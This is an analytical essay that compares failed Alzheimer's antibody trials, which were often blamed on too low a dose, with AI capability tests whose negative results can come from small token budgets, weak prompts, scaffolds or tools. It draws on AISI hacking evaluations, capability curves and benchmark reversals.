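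Roche then ran the two GRADUATE trials, which raised the dose over nine months to 510 mg every two weeks, about 4.5 times the earlier maximum. Bateman, Smith and colleagues (2023), in *Two Phase 3 Trials of Gantenerumab in Early Alzheimer's Disease*, found that the drug now removed a lot of plaque, leaving amyloid levels 66 and 56 centiloids lower than on placebo in the two trials. On this scale, 100 is typical of Alzheimer's patients and 0 of healthy young people. But patients on the drug declined only 8% and 6% more slowly than those on placebo, according to *Anti-Amyloid Therapies for Alzheimer's Disease and the Amyloid Cascade Hypothesis*, and neither difference was statistically significant. About a quarter of patients on the drug had brain swelling on their scans, though most of them had no symptoms.

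Roche was therefore right that the first trial had been an inadequate test, but a better test still didn't show that the drug worked. A small benefit remains possible, because combining the two GRADUATE results gives a difference of −0.25 points, with a confidence interval from −0.50 to 0.00.

One can also still argue that the dose was too low. 2 Minute Medicine, a site that summarises medical studies, notes that gantenerumab removed less plaque than earlier research had suggested it would. Only 28% and 27% of treated patients in the two GRADUATE trials got below the threshold for a positive amyloid scan. Even before the GRADUATE results, Roche was testing trontinemab, which joins gantenerumab to a molecule that carries it into the brain. Roche began Phase III trials of trontinemab in 2025. If it works, it will be much more plausible that gantenerumab failed in the GRADUATE trials because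 too little of it reached the brain.

### Solanezumab: a promising subgroup, then a higher dose

Eli Lilly's solanezumab binds single molecules of amyloid-beta rather than plaques. Lilly first tested 400 mg every four weeks in EXPEDITION 1 and 2, which enrolled 1,012 and 1,040 patients with mild to moderate Alzheimer's disease. EXPEDITION 1 failed, but its mildly affected patients did better on tests of thinking and memory. While the second trial was still running, Lilly changed that trial's main outcome to those tests in mildly affected patients. *A Critique of the Drug Discovery and Phase 3 Clinical Programs* reports that EXPEDITION 2 also failed on the new outcome, although the two trials combined showed a benefit in the mild group.

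EXPEDITION 3 therefore enrolled 2,129 patients with mild disease, again at 400 mg. On a 90-point test of mental ability, patients on solanezumab declined 0.80 points less than those on placebo, with a confidence interval from 1.73 points less to 0.14 points more. Both trials that mainly targeted this promising subgroup had now failed.

Another explanation was that 400 mg was too little. The A4 trial was already testing that dose in people with raised amyloid but no impairment, and in 2017 its organisers quadrupled the dose to 1,600 mg and extended the trial to 240 weeks so that participants would spend longer on the higher dose. Sperling, Donohue and colleagues (2023) report in *Trial of Solanezumab in Preclinical Alzheimer's Disease* that, among the 1,169 participants, those given solanezumab did no better than those given placebo. The drug's effect on a combined score of mental ability,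 where higher is better, was −0.30 points (−0.82 to 0.22), which slightly favours placebo. The researchers had designed the trial to detect a benefit of at least 0.53 points, which the confidence interval excludes.

Sperling and colleagues speculate that the higher dose may even have harmed people by removing too much of the single-molecule form of amyloid-beta. That would mean the dose was too high, whereas researchers had blamed the programme's previous failure on a dose that was too low.

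A4 was an imperfect retest of the EXPEDITION trials because it enrolled healthier people, and about 970 of them had joined before the dose increase. It is still fairly strong evidence against solanezumab, because amyloid continued to build up in the treated group, though more slowly than on placebo. Solanezumab doesn't bind plaques, so it probably wouldn't clear them at any dose.

### Crenezumab: four times the dose, then two more increases

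Genentech, a Roche company, tested crenezumab in two Phase II trials at doses of up to 15 mg per kilogram every four weeks. Both trials failed, but patients with milder disease seemed to decline more slowly. The report on one trial, *Amyloid positron emission tomography and cerebrospinal fluid results*, suggested that earlier treatment and higher doses might work better.

The Phase III trials, CREAD and CREAD2, tested 60 mg per kilogram in 813 and 806 patients with early disease. As expected, blood levels of the drug were four times higher than before. In January 2019 Roche stopped both trials for futility after an interim analysis of CREAD. *Evaluating the Safety and Efficacy of Crenezumab vs Placebo in Adults* (Ostrowitzki, Bittner and colleagues, 2022) reports no slowing of decline in CREAD and no significant effect on amyloid in brain scans.

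Because CREAD ended early, only 174 patients had final scores. The trial's confidence interval excludes the 30% slowing that its designers had hoped for, but not a benefit as small as lecanemab's. In CREAD2, patients on crenezumab had declined by 1.30 points less than those on placebo at week 77, a slowing of 41%. That result came from 27 people, and Ostrowitzki, Bittner and colleagues considered the scattered differences in both trials consistent with chance.

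Another trial tested crenezumab in Colombia, in members of an extended family who carry a mutation that almost always causes Alzheimer's disease in middle age. *Safety and efficacy of crenezumab in cognitively unimpaired carriers* (Tariot, Lopera and colleagues, 2026) reports on 169 carriers followed for five to eight years. The researchers raised the dose from 300 mg to 720 mg every two weeks, and later offered 60 mg per kilogram every four weeks. Carriers on crenezumab scored 0.33 points a year better than those on placebo on a 100-point test of mental ability, but the confidence interval ran from −0.48 to 1.13.

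Tariot and colleagues found no relation between how much drug people had received and how they fared. They still call insufficient dosing "a substantial concern", since most of those who reached the top dose did so only after the fourth year. Their concern is fair, and it shows how hard it is to rule out too low a dose as the reason a trial failed, even after the dose was raised twice.

### Aducanumab: the disputed case

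Biogen tested aducanumab in EMERGE and ENGAGE, two trials with the same design. In March 2019 it stopped both for futility, based on data from about 1,750 patients. Seven months later it announced that further data had changed the results. *Two Randomized Phase 3 Studies of Aducanumab in Early Alzheimer's Disease* (Budd Haeberlein, Aisen and colleagues, 2022) reports final results in which high-dose patients declined 22% more slowly than those on placebo in EMERGE, but 2% faster in ENGAGE.

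Biogen attributed the difference to dose. About two-thirds of the patients carried APOE ε4, a gene variant that raises the risk of brain swelling. Carriers in the high-dose group at first received at most 6 mg per kilogram, until Biogen raised their limit to 10 mg in 2017. ENGAGE had recruited faster, so more of its patients had spent months on the lower dose. When Biogen looked only at patients who had joined late enough that they could have received 14 doses at the full 10 mg, decline was about 30% slower on the high dose in EMERGE and 27% slower in ENGAGE.

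Tristan Massie, the FDA statistician who reviewed the application, argued that ENGAGE contradicted EMERGE and that Biogen's explanation rested on analyses the company chose after seeing the results. He was also concerned that patients who developed brain swelling could guess they were on the drug, which might have influenced their scores.

Biogen's underdosing explanation also can't account for why the low-dose group in ENGAGE did slightly better than the high-dose group, by about 0.2 points. Chance might explain the whole disagreement between the two trials. If aducanumab had the same effect in both, a gap as large as the one between their high-dose results would still occur about one time in 20. Combining the two high-dose results gives a benefit of 0.18 points, with a confidence interval from a benefit of 0.39 to a harm of 0.03.

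In November 2020, none of the FDA's 11 outside advisers voted to accept EMERGE as the main evidence that aducanumab worked. The agency approved the drug anyway in June 2021, because it judged that removing plaque was reasonably likely to help patients, and required another trial to confirm the benefit. Biogen dropped the drug in 2024, saying it wanted to focus on other Alzheimer's treatments, and ended the confirmatory trial before it could show whether the drug helped patients.

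Lecanemab and donanemab make Biogen's account more plausible. Both drugs remove plaque and slowed decline in large trials, and the FDA has fully approved them. The benefit in EMERGE is similar to lecanemab's, so it may well be real. But the success of related drugs doesn't show that ENGAGE failed because of its dose, and high-dose patients in ENGAGE also lost a good deal of plaque.

*Pharmacological and Clinical Heterogeneity of Anti-Amyloid Monoclonal Antibodies in Early Alzheimer's Disease* combined the large trials of aducanumab, gantenerumab, lecanemab and donanemab. On average the drugs slowed decline by 0.42 points, but results varied between trials much more than chance would normally produce. One possible reason is that patients benefit only when a drug removes nearly all their plaque. About three-quarters of patients on donanemab fell below the threshold for a positive scan within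 76 weeks, compared with just over a quarter on gantenerumab after 116 weeks. This explanation fits the evidence fairly well, but researchers developed it partly from these same trials.

Gantenerumab may have needed to reach the brain in larger amounts, while solanezumab and crenezumab seem more like drugs that wouldn't have worked at any practical dose. After the first failures, people could have blamed a low dose for all three.

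### Why people blame the dose

A company that has spent hundreds of millions of dollars on a drug has a strong reason to prefer an explanation that justifies continuing its development, and researchers who have spent their careers on the underlying theory have a similar reason. They may be sincere and even correct, as Roche was about its first trial. A failed trial can't refute the claim that a higher dose would work, because it provides no direct evidence about doses it did not test. Someone can always propose a higher dose unless side effects make it impossible.

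A large trial also has many subgroups and measurements, and a few will look encouraging by chance. After bapineuzumab, another amyloid antibody, failed in Phase III, researchers found possible signs of an effect in small subgroups but did not replicate them, according to *Monoclonal antibodies and small molecules*.

Such signals tend to shrink on retesting because researchers follow up the largest effects they find, and chance has usually exaggerated those effects. London and Kimmelman (2015) call this the winner's curse in *Why clinical translation cannot succeed without failure*. It applies to the result in mild patients in EXPEDITION 1 as well as to impressive Phase II results.

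A failed trial can also have many plausible explanations. In *Beyond the P Value*, Li, Dong and colleagues (2026) offer a method for working out why a cancer trial failed. Their list of possible causes includes the wrong patients, too few patients, a poor regimen, patients who did not follow the treatment plan and unsuitable statistics. Each of these has probably caused a trial of a working drug to fail at some point, but almost any failed trial will have at least one of them. Li and colleagues urge extreme caution about evidence that comes only from subgroups.

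Their first example of choosing the wrong patients is gefitinib, a lung cancer drug that turned out to work in people with a particular mutation. Successes like this make good teaching cases, and doctors use the resulting drugs every day. A drug that fails twice is easier to forget, especially since companies often don't publish trials of failed drugs.

### Why retested drugs are not typical failures

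Companies prefer to retest promising drugs, which can greatly inflate the success rate of retests. Suppose 100 drugs fail and 10 of them would work at a higher dose. Encouraging signs appear in 6 of those 10 and, by chance, in 9 of the other 90. Companies retest these 15 drugs in trials with 90% power, and on average 5.4 of them, or 36%, succeed.

The success rate among retests is then 36%, although only 10% of the failed drugs would work at a higher dose. Of the 85 drugs that nobody retested, 4 would have worked, or just under 5%. Applying the 36% to those drugs would overestimate their chances more than sevenfold. The size of the error depends on how well the encouraging signs separate drugs that would work at a higher dose from those that wouldn't, and nobody has measured that.

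Nobody appears to have counted the failed drugs that companies have retested at a new dose, or how many of them then worked. The closest figures are for drug repurposing, which includes reviving abandoned drugs as well as trying approved drugs in new diseases. *Drug repurposing* cites reviews that put its success rate at about 30%, compared with about 10% for new drugs, but also cites work that found no consistent advantage. These figures don't measure how often a higher dose makes a drug work in the disease where it first failed.

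We can't get that number from the Alzheimer's failures either. Alzheimer's is unusually hard to treat, and a successful drug would have an enormous market, so companies had reason to retest antibodies on weaker evidence than they would have accepted for other diseases. These retests were therefore probably more likely to fail than retests of drugs for other diseases.

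## Token budget as the dose in AI capability tests

Evaluators can raise the dose in an AI test by giving the model a larger token budget, and several groups did so in 2026. The extra tokens raised scores a lot on some kinds of task and hardly at all on others.

### How an agent uses up its tokens

A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word. An AI agent is a model working in a loop. It reads the task, writes some reasoning and a command, and receives the command's output. It then rereads everything so far before writing the next command, and this rereading uses most of the token budget. Suppose each step adds 1,000 tokens of new text. The model processes 10,000 tokens at step 10 and 100,000 at step 100, so the first 50 steps use 1.3 million tokens and the first 100 use 5.1 million. A cap of 2.5 million would stop this agent after 70 steps.

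Token budgets usually count text again each time the model rereads it, even though computers can store that text and process it again with little computation. In *When Agents Slow Down*, Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026) gave agents 100 million tokens per session. One session used all 100 million, of which only about 3 million were not already stored. Long runs also exceed the amount of text a model can read at once, so evaluators use compaction, in which the model replaces older text with a summary.

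A token cap cuts off the longest tasks first. For each of 211 software tasks and 78 hacking tasks, AISI found the fewest tokens any model had needed to solve it. A task that would take a skilled person twice as long needed about 1.6 to 2 times as many tokens (a power law with an exponent of roughly 0.7 to 1.0). AISI estimates that an expert would take about 20 hours to complete The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network. No model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens.

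A model can also fail at long tasks with plenty of tokens left. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) found that, on a collection of mathematical programming puzzles, the tokens used per correct answer grew more slowly than the time strong human solvers needed. But the models' chance of success fell exponentially with that time, so reliability limited them more than token use did.

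### Building a capability curve

A capability curve shows a model's score at every budget up to the cap, and evaluators can draw one from a single set of long runs. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, start with a curve for each run:

S_i(t) = s_i · 1(κ_i ≤ t).

Here s_i is the final score of run i, which on most benchmarks is 1 if any of the model's answers was correct and 0 otherwise. κ_i is the number of tokens the run had used when it first reached that score. The term 1(κ_i ≤ t) equals 1 once the run has used that many tokens and 0 before then. Averaging over all N runs gives the curve for the model:

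S_agg(t) = (1/N) · Σ S_i(t).

Suppose a model attempts a task five times. It succeeds after 0.8 million, 3 million and 9 million tokens, and the other two runs fail. The curve is at zero until 0.8 million tokens, then steps up to 20%, to 40% at 3 million and to 60% at 9 million. An evaluator who stopped every run at 2 million tokens would have reported 20%. (The match isn't exact, since a model that knew it had only 2 million tokens might have worked differently.)

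### Gains from larger budgets

McFadyen and colleagues, most of whom work at AISI, covered 12 models and seven benchmarks, though not every model took every benchmark. In the main experiment, three generations each of Anthropic's Opus and OpenAI's GPT-5 models attempted five benchmarks. Each model attempted each task five times when it was told whether each answer was correct, and five times when it was told only that its answer had been saved. It could submit up to 999 answers, but the run ended if it kept giving the same one. The other two benchmarks were hacking tests that AISI had already run, only with feedback on whether answers were correct.

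The table shows the average gain from raising the token budget above the usual published level. The last column gives that gain per tenfold increase in the budget.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Usual budget (tokens) | Raised budget (tokens) | Gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 12 | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 100 | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
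| TerminalBench (command-line work) | 86 | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 100 | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 100 | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

HealthBench is the clearest evidence that more tokens don't always help, because 625 times the usual budget added almost nothing. SWE-Bench Pro also gained little, although its budget only about doubled. TerminalBench's gain of 1.3 points was similarly small, but it is quite large for a budget increase of just 37%. McFadyen and colleagues measured both software benchmarks from the top of the usual range, while AISI started from 1 million tokens and reports that raising the budget to 10 million improved performance on software tasks by about 25%.

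The two largest average gains, on FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam, are also the least certain. On both tests, the gains varied between models by about as much as the average gain, and the 11.7-point average on FrontierMath is equal to 1.4 problems out of 12.

Extra tokens seem to help most when the agent can check its own work, for example by running a program. On Humanity's Last Exam, models gained 15.5 points when they learned whether each answer was right and 8.3 when they didn't. Hacking offers this kind of feedback because attackers can usually see whether a break-in has worked. *Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) reports that agents improved at attack challenges with larger budgets, but that defensive investigations did not scale in the same way. Small budgets are therefore probably a bigger problem in tests of hacking than in tests of medical advice.

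Models also don't always use the extra tokens a larger cap allows, just as patients don't always take the dose in the protocol. On every benchmark except TerminalBench, more than 90% of the runs without feedback ended because the model kept repeating an answer. A higher cap could not have helped those runs, though a different prompt or scaffold might have.

### The slope at the cap

To judge whether a score would have kept rising, McFadyen and colleagues calculate the slope over the last doubling of the budget:

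g = (y(cap) − y(cap/2)) / log10(2).

Here y(cap) is the score at the full token budget and y(cap/2) is the score at half of it. Dividing the difference by log10(2), about 0.30, gives g, the gain in score per tenfold increase in tokens. If a model scores 60% at 5 million tokens and 63% at 10 million, g is 3 / 0.30, or about 10 points. The 63% is then a lower bound on what the model could do with more tokens. At 100 million tokens it might score 73% if the slope held, but less if the curve flattened.

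McFadyen and colleagues treat a slope below 1 point as weak remaining growth, but in tests of this size one or two runs can move a result across that threshold. With 100 tasks and five runs of each, one run that succeeds in the second half of the budget gives a slope of 0.7, and two such runs give 1.3. With FrontierMath's 12 problems, one late success gives a slope of 5.5. A slope of 10 on a large benchmark is good evidence that the budget was too small, but a slope near 1 could easily be chance.

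By this measure, all six models on TerminalBench were still improving at the cap, as were all ten models tested on AISI's shorter hacking tasks. On The Last Ones, three of the five models were still improving. The curves had flattened for the oldest model, Sonnet 4.5, which seemed unable to get any further, and the newest, Mythos Preview, which had already completed most of the attack. A flat curve means extra tokens have stopped helping, but only its height shows whether the model is stuck or has nearly finished.

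### Hacking tests with 50 million tokens

The case for larger budgets is strongest in hacking. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes tests with Irregular, a company that evaluates the security risks of AI. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns of the agent's loop. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after they had used more than 10 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget added about the same amount to the success rate, so an increase from 25 to 50 million tokens raised it roughly as much as an increase from 1 to 2 million.

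AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives an example of a false negative caused by a token cap. With 2.5 million tokens per attempt, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks every time but fell short on the sixth. Once AISI removed the cap, the model solved that task on every attempt too. Mythos Preview solved all six within the cap, so the same budget was enough for one model but too small for another of about the same age.

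AISI knows that this cap understates what models can do, but keeps it so that it can compare new models with old ones. For this comparison, it estimates each model's time horizon, the length of task, measured in human working time, that the model completes 80% of the time. For the most capable models, the estimate rises from roughly 2 hours at 2.5 million tokens to 14 hours at 50 million. For another recent model, it rises from about 40 minutes to 4 hours.

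The 14-hour figure is unreliable because the longest task in the suite in May took an expert 12 hours, and only six took eight hours or more. Unless AISI has since added longer tasks, it has extrapolated beyond the tasks it tested. But the increase from 2 hours is so large that the token budget clearly matters, even if the exact figure is wrong.

The budget also affects how fast AI seems to be improving. For models released over the previous year, AISI's trend in time horizons was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. For example, if horizons doubled every 4.8 months at the smaller budget, they would double about every 3 months at the larger one.

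### Why newer models gain more

Newer models do better even at a fixed budget. On The Last Ones, AISI found that the average number of steps completed with 10 million tokens rose from 1.7 for GPT-4o, released in August 2024, to 9.8 for Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. Newer models also tend to make better use of tokens beyond the first 10 million. Older ones often lost track of what they had done or failed to recover from a mistake, and more tokens then made the attempt longer without making it succeed.

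Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of making a fatal mistake at each step. It has a 37% chance of getting through 100 steps without one, but less than a 1% chance of getting through 500. If a newer model cuts the risk to 0.2% per step, the chances rise to 82% for 100 steps and 37% for 500. On a 500-step task, a 500-step budget is therefore almost useless to the older model but lets the newer one succeed more than a third of the time.

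McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models solved more tasks on all six benchmarks in their analysis, and solved them more reliably from one run to the next on five. The newer models used significantly fewer tokens per solved task on only four. Most of the improvement at large budgets therefore came from solving harder tasks and failing less often.

Training may also be part of the explanation. In *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, Tillman (2026) argues that early reasoning models benefited from extra computation only up to the amount they had used per task in training. A model trained on reasoning chains of up to 100,000 tokens would gain nothing from using a million. Tillman thinks AI companies have learned only in the past year or so to train models that keep improving well past that point, and perhaps only in some fields. The idea is plausible, but outsiders can't easily check it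 because they don't know how much computation companies use per task in training.

In McFadyen and colleagues' data, newer models clearly gained more per tenfold increase in token budget on AISI's hacking tasks, TerminalBench and FrontierMath, but the relation was weak or absent on the other three benchmarks. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* reports that the largest useful budget has grown over time, while the gain per token shows no consistent trend. Some of the growth in token use comes from models completing larger tasks, which take more computation, as Greenblatt (2026) points out in *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*. A small token cap produces false negatives whether or not larger tasks explain the growth.

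### How the curve compares with a drug's

The average score of AI agents over time can follow the same formula as a drug's dose-response curve. ByteDance Seed's *EdgeBench* (2026) gave five models at least 12 hours on each of 134 tasks, in fields from software to mathematical proof, and fitted the average score with

S(t) = Smax / (1 + (tmid/t)^β).

Multiplying the top and bottom by t^β gives Smax · t^β / (tmid^β + t^β). This is the Emax model with working time replacing dose, the time to reach half the maximum score (tmid) replacing ED50, and β replacing the Hill coefficient. The formula fitted each model's average very closely, and a fit to the first 6.5 hours predicted the remaining 5.5 hours to within about a point.

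The fit doesn't mean that computation acts on a model the way a drug acts on the body, since three other S-shaped formulas fitted almost as well. On single tasks, scores often stayed flat for hours and then jumped, so the smooth curve appears only in the average over many tasks. ByteDance's explanation is that solving one part of a task helps an agent solve other parts, until few remain.

The similarity helps explain why some AI curves seem to have no plateau. The middle of an Emax curve is nearly straight when plotted against the logarithm of the dose. AISI saw no plateau on its simulated network attacks up to 100 million tokens, and raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million improved performance by as much as 59%. Those curves may flatten at a larger budget.

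The biggest difference is what limits the dose. Side effects eventually make a higher dose of a drug worse for the patient, whereas the main limit on tokens is cost. At AISI's cap of 50 million tokens, the average run cost about $10 and the most expensive less than $60, but an evaluator needs many such runs. At $10 each, five runs on each of 71 tasks would cost about $3,550 for a single model. AISI's *Optimal stopping* (2026) reports that some evaluations now need hundreds of millions of tokens.

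An attacker needs only one success and can afford many failures. Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* describes a model that exploited a flaw in a cryptographic scheme in 1.7% of runs. Each run cost $3.81, so a success cost $224 on average. A report that gave only the success rate would make the model look nearly harmless. As the token budget grows, the cost per success usually falls at first because more runs succeed, then rises as tokens go into runs that will never succeed. An evaluator who stops at the budget with the lowest cost per success can still miss successes that a determined attacker would pay for.

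Extra tokens can also do harm, because a model may find the right answer and then replace it with a wrong one. McFadyen and colleagues' curves can't show this because they score each run by its best answer. This is a little like judging a drug by each patient's best day. Counting only the first or the last answer lowered the scores on most benchmarks, especially HealthBench.

### One long attempt or several short ones

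Testers can use the same number of tokens for one long run or several short ones, much as the same daily amount of daptomycin could be given in one dose or several. McFadyen and colleagues compared one run with the full budget to ten runs with a tenth of the budget each, and counted a task as solved if any run solved it.

| Benchmark | One long run | Ten short runs | Total tokens at which ten runs pull ahead |
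|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 62.5% | 65.3% | 9–10 million |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 41.7% | 60.6% | 219,000 |
| TerminalBench | 65.7% | 72.0% | 5–10 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 67.3% | 70.1% | 23–30 million |
| HealthBench | 50.1% | 78.4% | 23,000 |

With a small token budget, several short runs do better than one long run on the two question-and-answer benchmarks, where a model can produce a full answer with few tokens. On the other three, each run needs enough tokens to make progress, so splitting a small budget ten ways does worse than using it all on one run. Newer models also benefit less from splitting. On FrontierMath, the three newest did better with one long run.

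Short runs have an advantage only if someone can pick out the right answer from the ten. That is easy when a break-in either works or doesn't, and much harder with medical advice. The HealthBench figure is probably too high for another reason. An AI judge graded the answers, and its scores often differed from stronger judges' scores by more than 0.2 on a scale that mostly runs from 0 to 1. McFadyen and colleagues argue that these errors cancel out because they go in both directions about equally often. They would cancel in an average, but with ten runs the judge has ten chances to pass a poor answer by mistake.

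Long runs have an advantage on tasks where an agent can learn as it works. ByteDance gave Opus 4.8 a total of 12 hours on each of 17 tasks. One continuous run scored 43.0 on average, while the best of six separate two-hour runs scored 36.1.

Liu and colleagues found that this advantage eventually disappears. They rated solutions on the Elo scale, which is used in chess to turn wins and losses into ratings. If an agent starts afresh ten times and keeps its best solution, that solution will beat one from a single separate attempt 10 times out of 11, which is worth 400 Elo points. An agent that continues one long session must therefore gain more than 400 points per tenfold increase in tokens to do better than starting afresh. The agents they tested often beat that rate early on but fell below it later.

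On one packing puzzle, the crossover came at 38 million tokens. With a budget of 100 million tokens, three sessions beat one long session by 264 points, equivalent to winning about 82% of comparisons, and beat ten short sessions by 355 points, equivalent to about 89%. ByteDance's 12-hour runs may have ended before the agent reached its crossover, or two hours may have been too short for a fair comparison.

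A success rate therefore applies to a model with a particular token budget and way of using it, as *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (2026) also stresses. In a talk titled *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, the AI researcher Noam Brown proposed plotting performance against computation instead of reporting a single score. Many published results don't include even the one budget used. Of the 61 sources that McFadyen and colleagues checked for their seven benchmarks, 42 omitted the token limit and 34 omitted the number of attempts per task.

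## Prompts, tools, fine-tuning and the choice of model

A model with plenty of tokens can still fail a test because the evaluator gave it a poor prompt or the wrong tools. These mistakes correspond to a wrong regimen in a drug trial, while testing the wrong model is more like enrolling the wrong patients. Researchers have overturned negative results by fixing such mistakes, but they have often changed the method and the model at the same time. If a newer model succeeds, the older one may still have lacked the ability, so only a success by the original model shows that the original result was false.

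### Hacking tests that models failed and then passed

InterCode-CTF is a collection of 100 hacking puzzles of about high-school level. To solve one, a model has to find a hidden string of text, for example by decoding a file or exploiting a flaw in a program. In early 2024 Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 1.0 had solved 24 of 81 puzzles, or 29%. That December, *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues, 2024) reported an agent that solved 81 of 85, or 95%. But the agent used OpenAI's models, so the increase reflects both a better method and a better model.

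Their results for GPT-4o alone are more informative. In the basic set-up, the agent could take ten actions per puzzle and see only the last five results, each cut to 500 characters. GPT-4o solved 26 of the 85 puzzles with one attempt at each and 43 with ten. Turtayev and colleagues then let the agent see its full history, installed common hacking tools, allowed 30 turns and added a planning step. They also used ReAct, a loop in which the model repeatedly writes out its reasoning, takes an action and receives the result. With these changes and five attempts per puzzle, GPT-4o solved 79.

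The better agent must therefore have solved at least 36 of the 42 puzzles that the basic agent had failed ten times, so at least 86% of those negative results were false. No single change explains this, since the best agent solved only two to eight fewer puzzles when the researchers removed one improvement at a time.

Some of the gain may come from memorized answers. The agent occasionally submitted the answer to a different puzzle, which suggests that some answers were in the model's training data. Memorization could have raised both scores, but an agent with more turns also has more chances to recall an answer.

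Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for security flaws, had a similar experience with a test from Meta. CyberSecEval 2 gave a model a program's source code and asked for an input that would make the program crash or misbehave. Models did badly, and Meta's researchers concluded that they were unlikely to disrupt hacking or cyber defence in their present state. However, the test let a model reply only with the input, without reasoning in writing, running the program or correcting a near miss.

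Glazunov and Brand (2024) reran the test with an agent called Naptime, which could browse the code, use a debugger, run Python and take up to 16 steps per attempt. The table shows scores out of 1 on tasks that involve a buffer overflow, a flaw that lets input spill into neighbouring memory.

| Model | Original method, one attempt | Original method, 20 attempts | Naptime, one attempt | Naptime, 20 attempts |
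|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.26 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.99 |

Extra attempts alone did little for GPT-4 Turbo, and all the successes they added were partial. Most of the improvement came from the tools and the room to reason. GPT-3.5 Turbo hardly benefited, perhaps because it couldn't use the tools reliably. But even that result may be a false negative, because the prompt never told the models to look for a security flaw. When Glazunov and Brand added a sentence telling them to, Gemini 1.5 Flash's score rose from 0.26 to 0.72. They expected GPT-3.5 Turbo to improve in the same way.

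Better methods can also produce false positives. On a harder set of tasks, GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.76 with Naptime and 20 attempts. Glazunov and Brand then noticed that Meta had unintentionally left an easy way to crash many of the programs. With that shortcut removed, the score was 0.55, compared with 0.32 for the original method on the same tasks.

Glazunov and Brand thought models still had to improve substantially before they could help professional security researchers. The models that later did well in AISI's simulated network attacks are much stronger than those of 2024, so their results don't show that the 2024 models could have done the same with better tools.

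### A prompt that changed 17 results

Changing only the prompt produced one of the best-known reversals. In 2022 researchers assembled BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 23 tasks on which earlier language models had scored below the average human rater. When prompted to reason step by step before answering, one model beat the average rater on 17 of the 23.

Few reports of a reversal give a denominator like this, because most cover a single test that somebody had reason to doubt. Still, the 17 of 23 does not measure the effect of the prompt alone. The model that did best was not among those whose poor results had put the tasks on the list, so it might have passed some of them regardless of the prompt.

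Developers have since trained leading models to reason at length without any special prompt. Many models have a setting that switches this reasoning on or off, so an evaluator can still elicit too little by leaving it off.

### Fine-tuning as a method and as a new model

Fine-tuning can count as a method of eliciting a model's abilities or as a change to the model itself. OpenAI first trained GPT-4 to predict text, then trained it further to follow instructions and use tools. METR (2024) ran successive versions on 195 tasks, including programming, fixing broken servers and answering hard questions. With the same simple agent, the version trained only to predict text succeeded 5% of the time, and the version released in June 2023 succeeded 30% of the time.

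To get better results from the June version, METR then improved the prompts and tools and trained another copy of the model on 8,947 human ratings to pick the best of eight possible actions at each step. The success rate rose to 38%, but the increase could be due to chance.

OpenAI's extra training gave the public a better model, since the public could use only the later versions. But OpenAI, or a thief with a copy of the first-stage model, could use the same training to get more out of a model they already had. A company that tested only the first-stage model would have badly underestimated what a thief could do with it.

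OpenAI's training raised performance about as much as replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in METR's best agent. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* found that some improvements made after training helped as much as several times more training computation, at less than 1% of the cost. Gains this large are easy to mistake for the effect of a new model.

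METR tentatively concluded that it is hard to dramatically improve the performance of a model that has already been competently fine-tuned. The 5% is probably too low, since METR spent only a day or two on prompts for the first-stage model. The 8-point gain from METR's own work may also be too low, because METR could fine-tune GPT-4 only through a limited public service, and OpenAI had presumably already trained the model for similar tasks. A dangerous skill that no developer had tried to improve might improve more.

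### When a new scaffold helps

More recent comparisons differ on how much the scaffold matters, even for the same model. CORE-Bench tests whether an agent can reproduce the results of a scientific paper from its code and data. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42% with CORE-Agent, a scaffold that the benchmark's team designed to work with many models. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, a post by that team, reports that the same model scored 78% with Claude Code, Anthropic's scaffold for programming.

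The team then checked the remaining failures by hand. The automatic grader had rejected correct answers on eight tasks, in some cases over tiny rounding differences, and a ninth task was impossible because a dataset was no longer online. Fixing these problems raised the score to 95% and accounted for 17 of the 53 points that Opus 4.5 gained. Nobody had noticed the problems earlier, when the best agents scored around 20% and rarely got far enough to be marked down unfairly.

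METR (2026) also measured Opus 4.5's time horizon with Claude Code and found no benefit over its own simple ReAct loop. To see how much the result depended on chance, METR repeated the comparison on many random resamples of the data, and Claude Code came out ahead in 50.7% of them. For GPT-5, OpenAI's Codex scaffold beat METR's usual scaffold in only 14.5% of resamples. When METR gave Claude Code four times as many tokens, the preliminary time horizon estimate barely changed.

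The two findings are compatible if CORE-Agent was a poor scaffold for Opus 4.5 and METR's loop was a good one. CORE-Agent gave the model detailed instructions, which the benchmark's team suspects helped weaker models but held back stronger ones. The earlier Opus 4.1 scored almost 10 points higher with CORE-Agent than with Claude Code. The gain from a new scaffold therefore depends heavily on how well the old one suited the model, which may change from one model to the next.

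A scaffold can also be wrong for the setting. People normally use Codex and Claude Code interactively and check the work as it progresses, but METR's tasks involve no human. METR noticed that GPT-5 with Codex often ended its runs by offering further help, even though no user was present.

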